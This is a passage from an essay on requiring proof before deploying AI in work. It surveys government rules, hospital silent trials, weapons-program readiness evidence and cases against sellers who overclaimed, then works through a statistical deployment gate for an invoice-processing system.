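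Before an agency uses such a system, it must run tests to identify the risks and benefits, and assess the system's likely impact. Afterwards it must monitor the system, train staff and let people appeal. If the system performs poorly, the agency must stop using it until it has fixed the problem, or permanently if it can't.

The memo allows two exceptions. Winston & Strawn (2025) explains that small, short pilots may be exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. This is reasonable, because otherwise an agency would need evidence about a system before it could collect any. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or impede critical operations. The agency must publish such waivers and report them to the budget office, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. But the memo also makes the officer responsible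 for promoting AI in the agency, which gives the officer a reason to want a system in use when deciding whether to excuse it from testing.

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what 28 of them had done. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported its risk practices for all 90 of its deployed high-impact systems, and moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The deadline seems to have led agencies to stop using some untested or poorly documented systems.

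Other agencies complied only partly, or avoided the requirements by reclassifying their systems. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had the proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them. That may well have been correct, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But each agency decides for itself whether its systems are high-impact and so require testing. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had published no update, although agencies had known of broadly similar requirements since March 2024.

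The high-impact category may also be narrowing. In August, the government's personnel office advised agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). The European Union, by contrast, classifies many such systems as high-risk.

Homeland Security has gone further with a new AI policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any of the policy's requirements, including its bans on certain uses. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objects in FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026) that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule". Waivers must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, but the department's policy doesn't require independent review or public notice, and waivers don't expire.

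### High-risk AI in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places most obligations on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. For most of these uses, providers assess their own compliance. An organization that uses a high-risk system must follow the instructions, monitor how the system works and assign competent people to oversee it.

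The act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but sets no general minimum. A buyer will learn what accuracy the provider measured and can hold the provider to that figure. But the system may be less accurate on the buyer's cases, just as the sepsis model scored much lower outside its developer's own tests.

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them six days before that date. The law firm Cooley gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for most uses, including employment, and August 2, 2028, for AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices. It also lists August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which the original act already set as the date for older systems.

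The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Companies would have had to prove that their systems complied without knowing what would count as proof. Postponement was defensible, but like the waiting period proposed for AI laboratories, it ends on a fixed date whether or not the missing work is done.

Some systems will be exempt even after the deadline. According to Cooley, a provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before then can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not materially change. An employer could therefore buy a hiring system in 2028 that never had to pass the required tests. This exemption should matter less for AI that changes often, since a significant design change ends it.

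### Silent trials in hospitals

A silent trial is shadow running on a hospital's current patients, whose doctors don't see the AI system's results.

Suppose a hospital runs a sepsis model silently on 2,000 patients, of whom 100 develop sepsis. The model flags 200 patients, including 60 of those 100, so it catches 60% of the cases and 70% of its alerts are false. The records show that doctors had already started treating 40 of the 60 before the model flagged them. At most 20 patients could have benefited, or one for every ten alerts. A test on old data could produce the same accuracy figures, but a silent trial also shows whether the alerts would arrive in time with the hospital's own data feeds.

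Hiding the results also makes the system's accuracy easier to measure. When doctors can see the alerts, they treat the patients the model flags, which prevents sepsis in some of them and makes correct warnings look like false alarms. But a silent trial can't show whether doctors would act on the alerts or start to ignore them, so the hospital still needs a trial in which doctors see the alerts.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures of accuracy, but far fewer checked the system's output against what was actually wrong with the patients in that hospital, and those checks varied in thoroughness. Lana Tikhomirov, one of the researchers, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* that some trials used measures that weren't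 clinically useful. A hospital can therefore report that a system went through a silent trial without having learned much about the system.

Government authorization doesn't necessarily show that an AI medical device improves care. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study of 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorized. Researchers had evaluated only three for clinical effectiveness, and only 2.5% had a link to a registered prospective trial. Most AI devices reach the market after the manufacturer shows they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. That usually involves some performance testing, and software that only sharpens an image may not need a trial that measures patients' health. But a hospital that treats authorization as proof that a device will improve care is relying on a forecast.

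### Evidence from weapons programs

Researchers have not compared organizations that had to prove their AI worked before using it with similar organizations that did not have to. The best evidence that requiring proof first saves money comes from American weapons programs, which Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has assessed for decades.

GAO uses technology readiness levels, a scale that NASA began developing in the 1970s. Level 1 means scientists have observed the basic principle. At level 4, the main components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 7 it works in an operational one, such as an aircraft in flight. Level 9 means the finished system has succeeded in actual missions. GAO recommends that a program reach level 7 before it begins full product development.

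In *Assessments of Selected Major Weapon Programs* (2006), GAO compared programs by whether their critical technologies were mature when development began. Development costs rose by an average of 4.8% over the first full estimate in programs that began with mature technologies, and by 34.9% in programs that did not. GAO's report the following year gave similar figures, 2.6% and 32.3%, but this is only weak confirmation because it covered many of the same programs.

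Programs were not assigned at random to wait until their technologies were mature, so other differences between them may explain the difference in results. A program that needs an unproven technology is often trying to build something harder, such as a new kind of satellite rather than an improved truck, and might have exceeded its budget anyway. Managers who insist on mature technology may also be more careful about everything else. The lower average also comes from a small group, because few programs began with all their critical technologies mature.

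The way GAO measures cost growth also favors programs that wait. Suppose two programs each cost taxpayers $1.2 billion in total, with $200 million spent on making a new sensor work and $1 billion on everything else. The first perfects the sensor before development officially begins, then estimates and spends $1 billion on development, so its cost growth is zero. The second starts development at once, expects the sensor to take only $50 million, and estimates $1.05 billion. It spends $1.2 billion, so its cost growth is 14%.

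The first program still had an advantage, because the government could have stopped after spending $200 million if the sensor had proved impossible. Immature technology also plausibly raises costs, because one unsolved problem can hold up thousands of people working on the rest of the system. Requiring mature technology probably reduces overruns, but by less than the 30-point difference suggests.

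On this scale, a good benchmark score would put an AI system at around level 4, and a successful trial on an organization's real work at around level 7. The analogy is loose, because the rating no longer applies once the vendor replaces the model. Readiness levels also measure only whether a technology works, not whether it provides a net benefit.

A requirement to test first also does little if the people in charge can drop it, as the executives behind Canada's Phoenix pay system did with their pilot.

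### Sellers who overclaim

Rules against deceptive selling also require proof before use, at least in principle. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has long held that a seller needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. But sellers don't have to show the FTC that proof before the advertisement appears.

DoNotPay, for example, sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. In February 2025 the FTC finalized an order requiring DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to stop comparing its service to a real lawyer without evidence. The company also had to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023, some of them more than three years before the order.

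The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which protects investors, brought a case against Presto Automation that relates more directly to staffing decisions. Presto sold a voice system that takes orders at drive-through restaurants, and told investors that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers. In January 2025 the SEC found that people had to step in for the vast majority of orders. It ordered Presto not to break the law again but imposed no fine.

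Both agencies acted late because they generally learn about a false claim from complaints, news reports or the seller's own records, and then have to investigate. Their orders may discourage other sellers, though $193,000 is a small sum for a company that could win many customers with an exaggerated claim. Neither order would do much to help an employer that had dismissed its order-takers because it believed such a claim.

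Forecasts are harder to police than claims about the present. Investigators can test a vendor's claim that its system handles 80% of invoices today, but to challenge a prediction that it will do so by next year, they would have to show that the vendor had no reasonable basis for it. American law also protects many forecasts by public companies in investor lawsuits, if adequate warnings accompany them. The claims most likely to lead to anticipatory cuts are therefore among the safest for sellers to make. A contract that ties payment to results protects the buyer better, because the buyer doesn't have to prove that anyone lied.

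### Shopify and the burden of proof

Shopify, a Canadian company that provides software for online shops, has instead put the burden of proof on teams that want more people or resources. In April 2025 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published an instruction to employees requiring these teams to first demonstrate "why they cannot get what they want done using AI".

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a company tests AI on 100 jobs. It works for 30, fails for 30, and gives unclear results for the other 40. If the company has to prove AI capable before using it, people will do those 40 jobs. Under an instruction like Shopify's, the company won't hire anyone for them. With the same test results, the company staffs 70 jobs under the first rule and 30 under the second.

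Shopify's approach is less reckless than it may sound. It applies to requests for additional staff and doesn't require dismissing anyone. A team that can't hire this quarter can ask again next quarter, so most mistakes are fairly easy to correct. The instruction also makes people try AI on their own work, and they learn more from that than from a benchmark. Since models have often improved faster than forecasters expected, a manager who asks for a new trial before every hire may avoid creating a job that AI can soon do.

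But it is much harder to prove that AI can't do a job than that it can. A team can show only that the tools and methods it tried did not work. Its manager can always reply that a better prompt or next month's model might work. The teams that most need help have the least time to run a careful test. Lütke announced at the same time that performance reviews would include questions about AI use, so an employee who reports that AI failed may worry about seeming reluctant to use it.

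The instruction also requires evidence only from the team, which must explain why AI can't do the work. If the company turns down the team's request, the published instruction doesn't require anyone to check later whether AI did the work well. The work may go undone, or existing employees may do it in the evenings, and the company could count either result as a job that AI made unnecessary.

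## How to build a deployment gate for AI work

The hypothetical wholesaler has to write its own deployment gate because no regulator will do it. It should do so before anyone has seen a result, because afterwards people tend to choose a standard that the result meets.

The gate described here covers entering invoices in the accounts but not paying them. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a guide to AI agents for small and medium-sized companies, similarly recommends piloting AI for reports on problem invoices but avoiding autonomous payment.

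### Turn the claim into a number

The vendor projects that its system will process 80% of invoices without human involvement. To test this, the wholesaler has to decide which invoices count and what "process" means. One testable version is that, in an ordinary month, the system will enter at least 80% of all incoming invoices, including scans and credit notes, without anyone having to correct them later.

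The unit matters because developers often report accuracy per field, such as a date or an amount. *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025) reports that one tool read 94% of fields correctly. If an invoice has ten fields and errors are independent, 54% of invoices would be entirely correct. Errors probably cluster on difficult invoices, so the true share is probably higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from the 94% figure alone.

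Counting steps instead of whole cases causes the same problem. In *The Stochastic Gap*, Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) analyzed 251,734 purchasing cases at a multinational company. They treated a step as suitable for automation if the records held enough similar examples, what happened next was fairly predictable, and not too much money was at stake. Under one set of limits, 72.2% of steps qualified, but only 49.6% of cases consisted entirely of qualifying steps.

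Lobentanzer recommends measuring the outcome in the same units as the forecast. The wholesaler's budget is in hours, so the gate should also record that the director expects to save 720 hours a month.

### Measure the work before the system arrives

For the baseline, the wholesaler times its clerks over several weeks, including the end of a month, and counts the duplicates and wrong amounts that are discovered later. Without the clerks' error rate, it can't tell whether the system's mistakes are worse than the ones it already accepts.

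Some organizations have left this too late. Their staff already use AI and don't want to work without it, as METR found with software developers. METR has considered other designs, such as assigning each person to work with or without AI for a whole study. This stops people from holding back particular tasks, but they may be even less willing to take part, and the results are less precise.

The wholesaler has an easier option, because it can randomize invoices instead of people. It could have its six clerks enter a random 2% of invoices by hand, which is 180 a month, or three hours' work for each clerk. This would keep the baseline current and the clerks in practice. They may still become slower at a task they rarely do, which would make the system's advantage look larger than it is.

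### Run the system in shadow

During shadow running, a simple program lists every difference between the clerks' entries and the system's. A supervisor decides which entry is right without knowing which came from the system. The supervisor should also check some invoices where the entries match, because a clerk and the system can both accept the same forgery.

Faulty invoices need a separate test. If 1% of invoices are faulty, a random sample of 400 contains about four, and a system that never reported a problem would still be correct on about 99% of them. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that includes an invoice-checking task, therefore gives a separate score for the share of bad invoices the AI catches. The wholesaler can measure this share too by adding a few hundred old invoices with known faults, such as duplicates and bills for goods that never arrived, to the copies given to the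 system.

The vendor may suggest that clerks review only the entries the system is unsure about. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested this for the Singapore bank OCBC with two relatively small models. They allowed errors in up to 10% of the fields that skipped review. Even with that allowance, the bank could have skipped review for only 0.1% to 7% of fields by relying on the models' stated confidence. Asking a model five times and trusting the answers that agreed worked no better, because a model often gave the same wrong answer all five times.

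Jin and colleagues then built a separate scoring model, which considers where a value appears on the page and whether a second AI read it the same way. That raised the share sharply, to between 49% and 72%, but those figures allow an error in one field out of ten, which is far too many for a company's accounts. With a 5% limit, the share fell to 28% on the one set of real invoices. Stronger models may do better, but the wholesaler should test a system's confidence scores before relying on them.

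### Subtract checking and correction

The times from the wholesaler's trial can be turned into a general formula. Each completed invoice took a minute to check and, on average, 40 seconds to correct, while each returned one took seven minutes. The net saving is therefore

hours saved per month = 800 × s − 150

where s is the share of invoices that the system completes. If it completed none, the clerks would lose 150 hours a month clearing half-finished entries. Each percentage point is worth eight hours, so the system has to complete about 19% of invoices before it saves any time. At the measured 60%, it saves 330 hours.

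Suppose the supervisor has so far compared a random 400 invoices, of which the system completed 240. The 95% confidence interval for the true share is

60% ± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 400)

or about 55% to 65%. In hours, that is a saving of about 290 to 370 a month.

This calculation assumes that the 400 results are independent. If all the invoices came from 20 suppliers, and the system could read either all of a supplier's invoices or none of them, the wholesaler would have only 20 independent observations, and the interval would run from roughly 40% to 80%. A sample should therefore include many suppliers, even if that makes it slower to collect.

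### Fix the threshold and choose who applies it

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) advises organizations to define acceptance criteria before deployment, based on results over many runs instead of single outputs. The wholesaler wants to know whether it could manage with two fewer clerks, who together work 300 hours a month. It could require the lower end of the confidence interval for monthly hours saved to be at least 300. After the first 400 invoices, the best estimate is 330 hours but the lower end is about 290, so the system fails. If the completion rate stays at 60%, a total of about 660 invoices would be enough to pass.

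*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the data company Scale AI, applies the same kind of rule. One system in its tests had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, above the 76% target, but failed because the lower bound of the estimate was 72.5%.

If the test invoices never change, people tend to adjust the system until it handles them well, which may not make it any better on new ones. Adjusting a system after a trial is often sensible. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, researchers ran a British hospital system in shadow and used the results to choose its settings. But results used to choose the settings can't also be an independent test of them. Chatrath and colleagues therefore use half of their cases to choose the settings and the other half to test them, and they require fresh cases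 if anyone changes the settings after seeing the test results. The wholesaler can easily do the same because it receives more than 400 new invoices every working day.

Repeated attempts make an inadequate system more likely to pass by luck. If it has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten. The gate should therefore limit the number of attempts or require a larger sample after each failure.

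The head of purchasing would be a good choice to decide whether the system has passed, since that person will have to deal with suppliers if invoices go missing. The company's outside accountant could check the figures. The vendor shouldn't decide, because it wants the sale, and neither should the finance director, who sponsored the project and has already put the savings in the budget. To prevent endless testing, the gate should also set a decision date and require written reasons for a refusal.

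### Rare, costly errors

A trial on a few hundred invoices can show how much time the system saves, but not whether clerks can safely stop checking its entries. That depends on how often it makes serious errors, such as recording the wrong bank account, which may be too rare to appear in a small sample.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) give surgeons a simple rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n, provided that n is above 30. The rule works because, if the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n.

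After 400 invoices without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 0.75%. The system completes 5,400 invoices a month, so that rate would mean about 40 serious errors a month. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the wholesaler needs about 3,000 invoices without a serious error.

Even that may be too few. Suppose a clerk costs $30 an hour, so a one-minute check costs 50 cents, and an undetected serious error costs $5,000. If the check would catch every such error, skipping it pays only if fewer than 1 invoice in 10,000 contains one. Showing that the error rate is that low takes 30,000 invoices without a serious error, or about five and a half months of completed invoices. The wholesaler needs only 660 invoices to establish the time saving, so the length of the trial depends on the rare errors.

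A good system can also fail a test that allows no errors. A system that makes a serious error on 1 in 3,000 invoices on average has only a 37% chance of getting through 3,000 invoices without one. The wholesaler could instead plan to test about 4,700 invoices and allow one serious error, which would support the same 1-in-1,000 limit and raise this system's chance of passing to 54%.

Limiting the damage an error can do often costs less than proving that errors are extremely rare. *Multi-Modal Vision vs. Text-Based Parsing* (2025) found that AI models misread bank account numbers far more often than other invoice fields, for example by confusing zeros with letters. Ordinary software can compare each account number with the one on file and send any mismatch to a clerk. Suppose the wholesaler stops checking only invoices under $500 that pass this comparison. If a mistake on one of them costs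 at most $500, skipping the check saves money at any error rate below 1 in 1,000, and 3,000 cases without an error are enough to support doing so. If half of the completed invoices qualify, collecting 3,000 takes about five weeks.

The 3/n rule applies separately to each kind of case, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for groups of patients in drug trials. If only 50 of the 3,000 clean invoices were credit notes, the error rate for credit notes could still be 6%. Large organizations have this problem too. Pal and Bhattacharya sorted the steps in records of 1.6 million events by type of item, amount, and whether a person or a computer had acted, and about one step in eight belonged to a combination with fewer than 1,000 examples. The wholesaler should keep sending rare kinds of invoice to clerks until it has tested enough of them.

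The upper limit isn't the most likely error rate, and treating it as one can also lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such caution may backfire in later calculations and recommends using all available information. If the wholesaler has reliable records from other companies that use the same system on similar invoices, it should use them. It would still need some cases of its own, because its suppliers and procedures may differ.

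### Hand over in stages

*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* distinguishes three arrangements. The first is silent deployment, another name for shadow running. With a human in the loop, a person reviews the output and decides whether to use it. With a human on the loop, the system acts first and people review some of its actions later. The wholesaler can move through them in that order, asking for more proof as the possible harm grows and the decision becomes harder to reverse.

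| Step | If it goes wrong | Way back | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up supplier records and run the system in shadow | Some wasted time and fees | Nothing to undo | A plausible forecast |
| Clerks approve every entry the system makes | Checking takes longer than expected | Return to manual entry the same day | 400 shadow invoices and timed checks that point to a saving |
| Invoices under $500 go in with only a sample checked | Up to $500 per error | Resume full checking the same day | 3,000 clean cases of this kind |
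| Larger invoices go in with only a sample checked | About $5,000 per error | Resume full checking the same day | 30,000 clean cases |
| Leave two vacancies unfilled | Backlogs and overtime | Months of recruiting and training | A measured saving whose lower end is at least 300 hours |
| Dismiss two clerks | Backlogs and lost knowledge | Former clerks may not return | The same saving in normal use for six months, including a year-end |

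Each step also needs a stopping rule, such as returning to full checking after two serious errors in a month. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends starting real use with human approval, limited permissions for the system and a tested fallback. The wholesaler can test its fallback by switching the system off for a day. Six clerks can enter a normal day's invoices by hand, but four would fall about 14 hours behind each day the system is off.

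The company should keep the staff it would need to reverse the decision until serious errors have had time to surface. A supplier may report a missing payment within weeks, but a duplicate payment may go unnoticed until the year-end audit. Keeping two clerks whose work the system has taken over costs $9,000 a month, so the gate should state when this period ends. Meanwhile, the clerks can clean up supplier records or help with other work. If someone resigns before then, the company can leave the position vacant once the measured saving is large enough.

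Careful testing is unlikely to decide whether the wholesaler survives, even if its competitors move faster. Its clerks can begin working from the system's output within weeks, and the longer waits apply to unchecked entries and dismissals. Even if the wholesaler got no benefit for three months, it would lose only about $30,000 of clerks' time.

The objection is much stronger for a company that sells the work it is delegating, such as a translation agency. Rivals that stop checking translations could cut their prices and take its customers before it finishes testing. The agency could start using AI immediately but have people check every translation, which would partly make up for the missing evidence. It would still have higher costs than those rivals, and if their systems turn out to be reliable, it will have lost business by being careful.

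### Test again when something changes

The wholesaler should repeat the test when the vendor changes the model or a new kind of case appears, such as invoices from a country with different tax rules. The pathology review lists changes to instructions, data sources and permissions as further reasons to retest. The wholesaler should also retest if errors rise among the entries that clerks still check.

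A new model makes the old test result out of date, but most of the work that went into the test can be reused. The wholesaler still has its baseline, its threshold and thousands of invoices with known correct entries. It can run the new model on 3,000 of those invoices and compare the results with the old model's. If the entries match on 2,900 invoices, the supervisor needs to examine only the other 100, because the wholesaler already knows whether the old model's entries were right.

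Saved invoices don't include this month's new layouts, and the vendor may have used some of those invoices to improve its system. The new model should also run in shadow on current invoices for a week or two while the old one stays in use. The contract must require the vendor to give notice of a change and provide access to the old model during the test. If the vendor won't agree, clerks should return to checking every entry after each update.

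Only some changes require a full retest. Chatrath and colleagues recalculate from existing results if only the target or a cost estimate changes. They can often rescore saved outputs if the definition of success changes. If the model, its tools or the kind of case changes, they run the system again.

A system that fails should also be retested, perhaps every quarter, because a better model may pass. How often to retest is largely a matter of judgment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found little direct evidence of how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

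### What to do on a forecast alone

A forecast is enough to justify training clerks to check AI output and cleaning up supplier records. Clean records also save time on manual entry, so much of that work will be useful even if the forecast is wrong. Forecasts and the suitability scores from Prunty and colleagues can also help decide which tasks to pilot.

A contract can give the wholesaler the right to expand without the obligation. The wholesaler might buy a three-month license for 1,000 invoices a month, with the right to extend it to all 9,000 at a fixed price. Suppose this right costs $2,000 and would save $12,000 if the system proves good enough to expand. The right is worth buying if the chance of that is above one in six, far below the 65% that the support company needed earlier to justify dismissing 60 agents. A company can also stay flexible with staff, for instance by hiring the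 next clerk on a one-year contract, although this moves some of the risk onto the clerk.

### Two published templates

The Agentic Automation Canvas (Lobentanzer, 2026) is a free online form that helps the users and developers of an AI system plan a project together. Its six parts cover the project's definition, what users expect, what developers consider feasible, governance, data and outcomes. For each expected benefit, users enter a baseline, an expected value and the number of cases a month. Users and developers both state how confident they are. If the benefit is time saved, the form subtracts the minutes people will spend on oversight.

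The canvas would have made the wholesaler's forecast more realistic before any test. The wholesaler expected the AI to complete 80% of 9,000 invoices, saving six minutes on each, or 720 hours in total. Allowing one minute to check each completed invoice lowers the expected saving to 600 hours. The measured saving was 330 hours, so the canvas would have removed 120 hours of the 390-hour gap between forecast and result. The other 270 hours came from the lower completion rate, the half-finished entries and the corrections, which the wholesaler discovered only in the trial.

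Lobentanzer suggests using the canvas to decide whether to start, continue or stop a project, but doesn't intend it as an enforceable contract. A company could use it to record what a gate requires, but would have to add the threshold, the sample size and someone with the authority to say no. Lobentanzer's team is applying the canvas to several projects and recording expectations in advance, but the paper reports no results from those projects.

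Chatrath and colleagues' READY framework is closer to a complete gate. A company chooses a reliability target for people and AI working together. It uses some of its cases to find the cheapest rule for sending work to human reviewers, then fixes that rule and tests it on other cases. Someone who didn't build the test checks that the cases represent the real work and that nobody used the test cases to choose the rule.

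Chatrath and colleagues tried READY with 16 AI systems on 750 questions about patients' medical records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at the 76% target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to a person, compared with 29.6% for Sonnet 5, whose stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. An employer that compared only their accuracy would have missed this difference in how many cases people would have to check.

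However, no human reviewers took part in this trial. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases sent to them. Another system, GPT-5.6-Luna, would have failed if reviewers had resolved less than 89%. The wholesaler could measure its own clerks' rate by planting mistakes among the entries they check and counting how many they catch. READY also leaves how to design monitoring after deployment to future work.

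The READY trial shows that the procedure can distinguish between systems on a benchmark, but no evidence shows that either template leads organizations to make better decisions. To test this, researchers could randomly assign AI projects to a template or to the usual planning process, then compare their expectation gaps a year later. They would need to include projects that managers cancelled because of the template, since preventing bad projects may be the template's main benefit.
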